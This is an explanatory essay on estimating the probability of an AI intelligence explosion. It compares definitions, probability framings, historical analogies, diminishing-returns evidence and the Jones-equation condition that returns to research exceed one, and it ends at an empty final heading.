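# How to Estimate the Probability of an Intelligence Explosion

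## What would a probability of an intelligence explosion be a probability of?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would do that research faster, and advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, but for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that the discussion had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at independent workshops. Leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research, and economists have started to model mathematically what might follow.

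Researchers and forecasters have begun to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion. Two people who both say "40%" may still disagree substantially, because the term has at least four definitions in current use and because one person may be assuming that AI has already taken over AI research while the other is not.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into three sentences, which Chalmers quotes in full. Spelled out, it runs like this:

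1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's argument is fairly solid as far as "could design even better machines". If people built the machine, and it is a better designer than people, it should be able to build something better than itself. The argument is weaker where Good says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good implicitly assumed repetition, in which one machine builds a second, which builds a third, and so on. Even with repetition, an explosion does not follow, because Good specified neither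 how big each improvement is nor how long it takes.

Chalmers gives an example in which machines keep improving without an explosion. A 10% gain in intelligence lets the next machine gain only 5%, which lets the one after gain 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. To reach an explosion, Good also needed to assume that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. That assumption could fail because returns diminish, as in the example, because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not reliably better designers.

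Good's paragraph also gives no timescale. If each machine needed twenty years to build its successor, people might still end up far behind, but few would call that an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating automated research as sufficient for runaway progress. In the paper's models, automated research isn't sufficient, because ideas may get harder to find or a scarce input may limit progress. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", opened a 2013 monograph with Good's paragraph and called the subject "an open problem".

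### Where AI progress comes from

Whether the loop runs away depends on what goes into it. Better algorithms are one source of progress. Researchers track them through algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or between nine and ten halvings.

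Data is another input. Developers have relied on text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. More recently, in fields such as mathematics and programming, models have learned from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses. Training compute produces the final model. Experimental compute tests research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. Inference compute runs finished models, whether to answer customers or to do research.

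Inference compute matters so much here because it sets the size of an automated workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that size from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a factor of ten either way and assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, the last input on the list.

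"AI improves AI" can refer to a change in any of these. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from AI that helps a little while people do almost all the work to AI that does everything, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense recursive self-improvement is already under way, but this leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will follow. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, in which better algorithms, data and training methods drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

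Many estimates start from full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every task in the field at least as well and as cheaply as people. This definition covers only what AI can do, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might keep employing people after that point because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

### Four definitions

Good defined an intelligence explosion by the level machines reach, far beyond human intelligence, and didn't specify how fast they get there. Chalmers described the level more vividly, as that of a system as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he allowed the last step to take decades.

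Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI driving progress so fast that years of advances happen in months or less. They acknowledge that a precise working definition still has to be developed. Any probability depends heavily on how many years of advances must happen in how many months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay constant. A temporary rise in the growth rate does not count. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a similar but looser condition, which can hold for a while and then lapse. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time.

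Some hypothetical futures show how much these differ. "Normal pace" here means the speed of progress just before AI takes over much of the research.

| Invented future | Humans left far behind (Good) | Years of progress in months (Chan and colleagues) | Growth keeps rising, people and chips fixed (Tadepalli) | Infinity at a finite date (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Burst.** Five times normal pace for six months, then a steady slide back to normal over a year | Depends where AI started | Yes, modestly | No | No |
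| **Creep.** Pace rises 10% a year for ever, with no added people or chips | Eventually | Only after about 15 years | In words yes, by the formula no | No |
| **Boom.** AI earnings buy ever more chips, and pace holds at ten times normal for five years | Very likely | Yes | No | No |
| **Cascade.** AI's abilities double after two years, then one year, then six months, without end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after four years |

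The burst produces two and a half years of progress in its first six months, and five and a half years of progress in eighteen months. It would look a lot like an explosion to an official trying to write safety rules during those eighteen months, but like a blip to a growth theorist. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think them quite likely, since AI will probably speed up some parts of model-building more than others, and the slower parts will then limit overall progress. Chan and colleagues say in a note that a software-driven explosion, as they define it, requires self-sustaining acceleration, so whether the burst qualifies depends on whether temporary acceleration can count as "self-sustaining".

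The creep is odder. Progress speeds up for ever and yet never reaches infinity, a pattern to which Ord devotes much of his paper. It fits Tadepalli's verbal description of a self-sustaining acceleration but fails the mathematical version, in which every 1% advance in technology must raise the growth rate by at least some fixed fraction of a percent. In the creep, that fraction dwindles towards zero. Tadepalli's stricter condition is also why, in that model, lasting acceleration and infinity in finite time amount to the same thing. (When AI progress crosses such thresholds is a question about returns to research, and needs its own treatment.)

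The boom fails Tadepalli's test because it needs ever more chips and because its pace stops rising once it reaches ten times normal. But these failures would matter little to people living through fifty years of progress in five.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a version of the cascade in which AI researchers run on computers, so each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop any actual computer from completing the series, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Taken literally, then, an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it has a probability of zero. Their definition makes sense as a description of an equation that might fit events well for a while,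 perhaps across an enormous range of capability, before it breaks down. Much the same is true of a definition that requires acceleration to last forever.

All four definitions also leave open what is supposed to be growing. Chalmers noticed that Good's argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Measuring growth in years of progress at the old pace avoids this problem, because rescaling changes the old and new trends alike, but it doesn't help when different abilities improve at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag. Ord objects that several recent models measure only how cheaply AI labour runs, so the quantity of labour explodes in them without any gain in intelligence.

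### Possible, conditional or dated

Even with a definition settled, "how likely is it?" can mean at least three things: whether an explosion is technically possible, whether it would follow if AI could do all of AI research, or whether it will happen by a particular year. Good answered two of these in the same paper. He considered an explosion certain given an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). The century ended without such a machine, but that tells us almost nothing about whether one would lead to an explosion.

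Chalmers attached a timeframe to each premise of his argument, along with the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. An explosion could therefore be possible and still never happen, for example because a government forbade it.

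Take someone who pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 70 of them an explosion is technically possible. Full automation of AI research arrives before 2036 in 60 of the 100, and 42 of those 60 are futures where an explosion is possible. In 12 of the 42, governments or companies hold the research back. That leaves 30 in which an explosion follows automation, though in 6 of the 30 automation comes so late that the explosion falls after 2035. Finally, in 3 futures without full automation by then, AI sets off an explosion before 2036 anyway, while people still do some of the research. This person can now say, with no inconsistency:

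- An explosion is technically possible: 70%.
- It follows, given full automation before 2036: 30 out of 60, or 50%.
- It happens before 2036: 24 plus 3 out of 100, or 27%.

The probability of an explosion before 2036 is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.27, where 0.40 and 0.075 are the chances of an explosion before 2036 with and without full automation by then. Multiplying the 60% chance of automation by the 50% chance of an explosion given automation gives 30% instead, because that product includes the six late explosions and omits the three that came without full automation. Without a deadline, the unconditional probability of an explosion is at least 33%, because it also includes the six late explosions and any in futures where automation arrives after 2035.

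New evidence can affect these estimates differently. If the same person became sure that nobody would hold the research back, the conditional figure would rise from 50% to 70%, but the figure for technical possibility would not change. Evidence that automation is coming sooner would mostly raise the dated figure.

Published numbers are just as easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor unaided will exist by the end of 2028. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, also gives a chance of about 60%, but for at least three years of progress happening in one year once AI has automated the research; for ten years of progress in one, it gives about 20%. Clark's estimate is for automation by a certain date, whether or not an explosion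 follows, while Forethought's estimates are for the speed of progress after automation, whenever that happens.

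## What can the history of other technologies tell us?

A natural way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to look at similar cases, which for AI are most obviously other technologies. Their history gives little reason to expect an explosion. Most technologies improve gradually, even when they help to improve themselves, and none has made decades of progress in months. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for more engines, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers that run on earlier chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that almost any technology counts as recursively self-improving if the term only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement.

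The economist Robin Hanson sharpened this argument in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson described cycles in which one tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve a third, which helps to improve the first. Occasionally, conditions are especially good and a whole set of tools improves quickly together, but these bursts usually end soon. By Hanson's count, at most three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

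Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Despite this head start, the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

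### Research gets harder

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), looked at Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working paper) also covers farming, medicine and the whole US economy. It defines research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers, which it usually calculates as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. For heart disease, it measures improvement by years of life saved and research effort by the number of published clinical trials.

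| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Diminishing returns (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9 | 5 | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | – |
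| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |

Overall, steady improvement has needed an ever-growing research effort, with some exceptions. Research productivity in cotton rose by about two-thirds if we count research on crop protection as well as seeds, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s before declining.

The last column, β, measures how steeply returns diminish. Each time a technology doubles, research productivity falls by a factor of 2 to the power β, which is a fall of 13% for chips and about 90% for the US economy. Productivity in chip research fell 18-fold because chips improved so much, even though each doubling made the next only slightly harder.

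Other economists dispute the interpretation. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the number of researchers working at the same time, even though research often takes years to pay off. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked 45 years of patents at US firms and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the rise at 50% since 1977 for the average firm, with wide uncertainty, and says that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. On this view, companies still find ideas as easily as before but get less growth from them.

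That might well explain part of the farming results, since average yields depend on whether farmers buy the new seeds. The explanation is less convincing for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip measures the technology fairly directly. Chips are also the technology in the table most similar to AI, so some diminishing returns are a sensible default assumption for AI too.

### Thorstad's objections

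In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises five objections, including diminishing returns, to the claim that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Thorstad begins by arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is fair, but how extraordinary the claim is depends on how an intelligence explosion is defined. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Chan and colleagues' definition requires only several years of progress in a few months, which is a much smaller claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

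Thorstad's second objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in the problem, not the researcher. This is a good argument that each unit of research effort will achieve less over time. But Thorstad acknowledges in a note that it isn't a claim about how much effort AI could supply. If effort grows faster than its productivity falls, progress still speeds up.

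Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go faster, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck would rule out infinite growth, but ten years of AI progress in one year would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. Thorstad's fourth objection, physical limits, has a similar weakness. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long. Limits like this show that growth must eventually stop, but not how far AI could get first.

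Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, the chess result depends on the scale used. On the Elo scale, a given gap in points means the same chance of winning at any level, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

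### Who does the research?

The biggest problem with the comparison is that people did nearly all the research in these other fields. Steam engines and corn could not do the research needed to improve them further. Chips are a partial exception, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers, but the chip industry still had to pay for 18 times as much human research to keep Moore's law going.

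AI could do most or all of the research that improves it. A better model could then provide more, faster or more capable researchers without anyone being hired. So a forecast depends heavily on how much research effort grows when the technology improves. For ordinary technologies this direct effect has been close to zero, so however many of them we studied, we would learn little about a case where it is large.

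Rough arithmetic shows that the rate of diminishing returns can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down when technology feeds back into research. Suppose that every doubling of chip density had automatically doubled the research effort going into chips. Research productivity would fall by 13% with each doubling, but effort would double, so progress would be 2 × 0.87, or about 1.74, times as fast as before. The next doubling would speed it up again. Under the same assumption, but with the US economy's β of 3.4, productivity would fall so steeply that progress would drop to about a fifth of its previous pace and would keep slowing. Both calculations start from a history of roughly steady growth, but only the first gives an explosion. AI has its own rate of diminishing returns and may run short of things other than researchers, so neither calculation is a forecast for AI.

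Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a related point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time. Then Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at just 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

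Someone with only a graph of the earlier stages would have expected the level to flatten again, but Fermi knew it would not because he understood what the neutrons were doing. Yudkowsky says that the behavior of uranium is not evidence about whether AI will explode. But the example shows why past fizzles can be a poor guide to the future when the quantity that caused them is changing.

Yudkowsky had explained Engelbart's failure in much the same way during the 2008 debate. He thought what mattered most was how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and that this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. A better mouse lets programmers work slightly faster without making them better at programming.

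### Three records, several theories

Yudkowsky also asked what history could show if we stopped looking for a single best comparison. His evidence includes three often-cited records, each compatible with opposing theories.

- **Human evolution.** Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that returns to improving a brain don't diminish sharply. But humans also have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so it's hard to separate the benefits of a bigger brain from those of a better-organised one, and evolution is a very different process from engineering.
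- **Moore's law.** Computing power grew exponentially, which looks like a strong return on research. But the research effort also grew exponentially, though more slowly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once suggested to Yudkowsky that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them, which would keep Moore's law on its old schedule. Yudkowsky thought that much faster engineers should produce a much faster Moore's law.
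- **Computer chess.** Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in Elo rating. But better programs changed the picture. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

Yudkowsky argued that a good theory should explain all of these records rather than treat one as the right model for AI, because they are all true. They describe returns on different investments, such as bigger brains, more researchers or better algorithms. He therefore proposed that each side of the debate give critics something to refute by writing down its return-on-investment curve, meaning how much extra ability it expects from a given investment in thinking, and stating which curves it believes history has already ruled out.

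The proposal is a good one, partly because it exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's own argument. He suggested that any curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have kept up Moore's law. The later estimate by Bloom and colleagues tends to support him for chips, because with a β of 0.2, progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown along with the chips. But the argument doesn't generalise beyond chips. A β of 3.4 fits decades of steady US growth, because the number of researchers kept rising, yet it gives no explosion in the same calculation.

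Hanson had a more basic objection to this way of reasoning. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he warned that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories. He wanted people to test them on familiar subjects, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to the distant future. In the debate, Hanson said he relied mostly on concepts from the study of economic growth because a wide community had already used them on many different events. Yudkowsky's concepts were largely his own, and he conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

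Hanson was right that a new theory deserves less trust than one with a track record. Later work partly addresses his concern. Cunningham and colleagues start with a standard 1995 model of economic growth that has a track record, since economists have compared it with data from many industries. They then add a link from AI's abilities to the pace of research. This link is the main thing in dispute, and it has no track record.

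### Which history?

In another 2008 post, also quoted by Yudkowsky, Hanson counted four times when growth had become much faster: with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he concluded that another jump was perhaps already due. He expected the transition to take a few years at most. The economy would then double every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now.

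In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. They disagreed about whether one system would quickly pull ahead of everyone else, so Hanson could consider that very unlikely and still expect the world economy as a whole to speed up enormously.

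*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) also found acceleration in estimates of world population going back to one million B.C. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea, and better technology lets the land feed more people, so the population's growth rate should rise as the population gets larger. The estimates broadly fit that pattern until the middle of the twentieth century, although the early figures are largely guesswork.

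Kremer's case is closer to AI than the steam engine is in one important way, because better technology produced more inventors. The loop was extremely slow because it depended on births and harvests, but growth did accelerate. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* concludes that, over the long run, people's ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than ideas have become harder to find.

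But even a long acceleration can stop, as Thorstad argues using the example of world population. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues extended the accelerating population curve and found that it reached infinity in 2026. World population this year is a little over eight billion. Growth slowed because families had fewer children as they got richer, so better technology no longer led to a larger population. Anyone who expects AI to keep accelerating needs a reason to think that better AI will keep speeding up AI research.

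The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of comparison. Someone who compares AI with steam engines and crops will expect gradual progress, while someone who looks at Hanson's four jumps or Kremer's population data will think a large acceleration is quite possible. Yudkowsky mentions an online commenter who instead put the idea of a technological singularity in the category of beliefs in a coming new world, which had a success rate of 0%.

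Reasoning from similar past cases often works well. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine all the steps. But this year's shopping is very similar to last year's, and Yudkowsky argued that the method gets less reliable when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. He said one sign of trouble is that everybody picks a different "obvious" comparison.

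Comparisons with earlier technologies still give good evidence that AI research will face some diminishing returns, and anyone who forecasts none should explain why AI would differ from nearly every field that economists have measured. Comparisons also offer a starting point. Someone who knew only that AI was a new technology should think an explosion unlikely, then adjust as they learn how much of its own research AI can do. Von Foerster's curve is a useful check on anyone who is confident that a trend will continue. But no earlier technology can show how much faster AI research would go if AI did the work, because none has taken over the research that improves it.

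## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

If research effort had doubled every time the technology did, progress in chips would have sped up, while US economic growth would have slowed down. Simple algebra generalizes this contrast into a condition for when a technology that does its own research keeps accelerating. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from that condition.

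### The Jones equation

In the early 1990s many economic models implied that a country with more researchers should grow at a faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fits it. Applied to AI, the central equation is:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". A is algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much A rises per month. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

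The power λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. In practice they probably make less, since two teams may chase the same discovery, and large teams are hard to coordinate. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases monthly progress by only 41%, and doubling monthly progress takes four times as many researchers.

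The power β (beta) is for ideas getting harder to find, and is the same β that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips and crops. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement per month:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.5, that growth rate falls by a factor of 1.41 each time efficiency doubles. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 17, 24 and 34 months. To maintain the original growth rate, the team would have to keep hiring.

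### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Twice as many chips run twice as many researchers, and so do algorithms that are twice as efficient. With C for the computing power that runs them:

L = C × A

Substituting this into the growth rate gives C^λ × A^λ on top and A^β underneath. Dividing A^λ by A^β leaves A to the power λ − β:

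growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays the same, so δ × C^λ is constant and only the last part can change the growth rate. If λ is bigger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, efficiency grows by a steady percentage.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies progress by 2^λ because the AI workforce doubles, and divides it by 2^β because ideas get harder to find.

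Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. As long as β is above zero, λ exceeds β exactly when r exceeds one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same model and the same threshold, and treats it as plausible but unproven that AI software clears it. (Readers who compare papers should know that Ord uses the letter r for something else, the whole power 1 + λ − β in the equation for the rate of improvement. That number also has its threshold at one, but it is otherwise different. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and everybody else's is 2.)

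### What r measures

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when research inputs double. If output doubles once, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

The inputs here are cumulative. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that doubling a company's research staff overnight doesn't immediately make its technology twice as good, because today's technology rests on all the work so far. The paper counts 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year.

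They also use a simple example to explain why the threshold is one. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. That adds 2 units, or 1%. At 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, which requires an output of 40. If doubling the input exactly doubles the output, growth stays at 1%. If the output more than doubles, growth speeds up, even though each doubling has to add twice as much input as the one before.

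Human population growth accelerated like this for a long time, then stopped accelerating. By Davidson and colleagues' rough figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

If research labour and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r can be estimated from those rates. For efficiency growth to stay steady, the boost from extra labour must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every year while efficiency doubled twice a year, r would be 2. This method doesn't require separate values for λ and β, but those values are needed to estimate how fast an explosion would go.

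### Three invented labs

Three hypothetical AI labs have just automated all their research, and each takes 12 months to double its efficiency for the first time. In this model, each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| Invented lab | λ | β | r | Successive doublings, in months | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runaway** | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Just under 41 months |
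| **Stalling** | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 … | No limit |
| **Crowded** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 … | About 75 months |

At the runaway lab, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. As in Solomonoff's series, the doubling times add up to a finite total, here 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

The stalling lab slows down even though AI does all of its research, but automation still helps it a great deal. A human team of fixed size, with the same β of 1.25, would need 12 months for the first doubling, 29 for the second and 68 for the third.

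The crowded lab has the same r as the runaway lab but accelerates more slowly. Its AI researchers duplicate much of one another's work, but its ideas also get harder to find more slowly. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ minus β, which is 0.5 at the runaway lab and 0.25 at the crowded one. The runaway lab reaches ten times its starting pace after about 37 months, when its algorithms are 100 times as efficient as at the start. The crowded lab takes about 68 months, and its algorithms have to become 10,000 times as efficient, so it never reaches that pace if software can't improve that much.

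A more extreme lab, with λ at 0.02 and β at 0.01, would also have an r of 2, but it would need 100 doublings to halve its doubling time, so its progress would look almost steady.

Historical growth rates alone aren't enough to estimate r. If the number of researchers doubled every year and efficiency doubled twice a year, that history would fit the runaway lab and the crowded lab equally well. To tell them apart, we would need to know what happens when the number of researchers departs from its trend, which steady growth can't show.

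The length of the first doubling matters just as much as r and doesn't depend on it. Davidson and colleagues treat the initial speed-up from automation as a separate question from whether progress accelerates afterwards. Suppose automation increased research labour so much that the stalling lab's first doubling took one month instead of 12. Its progress would slow from then on, but it would still complete six doublings in under ten months, compared with three years for the runaway lab in the table. If six doublings used to take six years, many people would call the stalling lab's progress an explosion, even though its growth rate only falls after the initial jump.

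### Adding up the loops

In the model so far, AI contributes only by adding more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers better researchers, mixed teams of people and AI, and research that needs computing power for experiments. Their condition doesn't require λ and β to stay constant.

They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In the Jones equation, for example, 1% more labour raises the rate of improvement by about λ%, so its elasticity with respect to labour is λ.

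A feedback loop is a chain of effects that starts with better algorithms and ends with faster improvement of algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the chain. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. The strengths of multiple loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds one.

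The threshold is one because the growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by A. When A rises by 1% and the rate of improvement also rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate increases only if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1%.

The automated lab in the Jones model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones, with a strength of 1 − β. The second runs through labour. Efficiency raises labour one for one, and labour raises the rate of improvement with an elasticity of λ, so the loop's strength is λ. The two strengths add up to more than one when λ > β, so the general rule gives the condition r > 1 for this lab, as it should.

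For AI research as it actually happens, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition into three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

- The return to research is r again, but for research effort as a whole. It is how many times efficiency doubles when people, AI researchers and experiments all double together.
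- The response of research effort to AI capability is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable and nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody understands well how AI's abilities turn into useful research.
- The response of AI capability to efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

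The product doesn't depend on the scale we use to measure capability. This matters because capability has no natural unit, and the measured growth of intelligence depends heavily on the scale. For example, if we replaced every capability score with its square, the last term would double and the middle one would halve, leaving the product unchanged.

The value of r depends on which inputs it includes, and estimates differ on this. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. If only labour grows while computing power stays fixed, the same history implies a lower r. Davidson and colleagues make this correction for chip technology. They start with an r of about 5 for all inputs, assume that human thinking makes up 60% of them, and get about 3 for thinking alone. In the three-term version, the 5 belongs in the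 first term and the 60% in the second.

The analysis so far covers only the growth of efficiency. Capability might not accelerate with it, for instance if models were close to a ceiling and better algorithms reduced the compute they need but made them hardly any smarter. Cunningham and colleagues add a fourth term for changes in how strongly capability responds to efficiency. Their best guess for this term is near zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a similar amount with each of many tenfold increases in training compute. That inference depends on better algorithms having the same effect on capability as extra training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the two differ.

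### Full automation is neither enough nor strictly necessary

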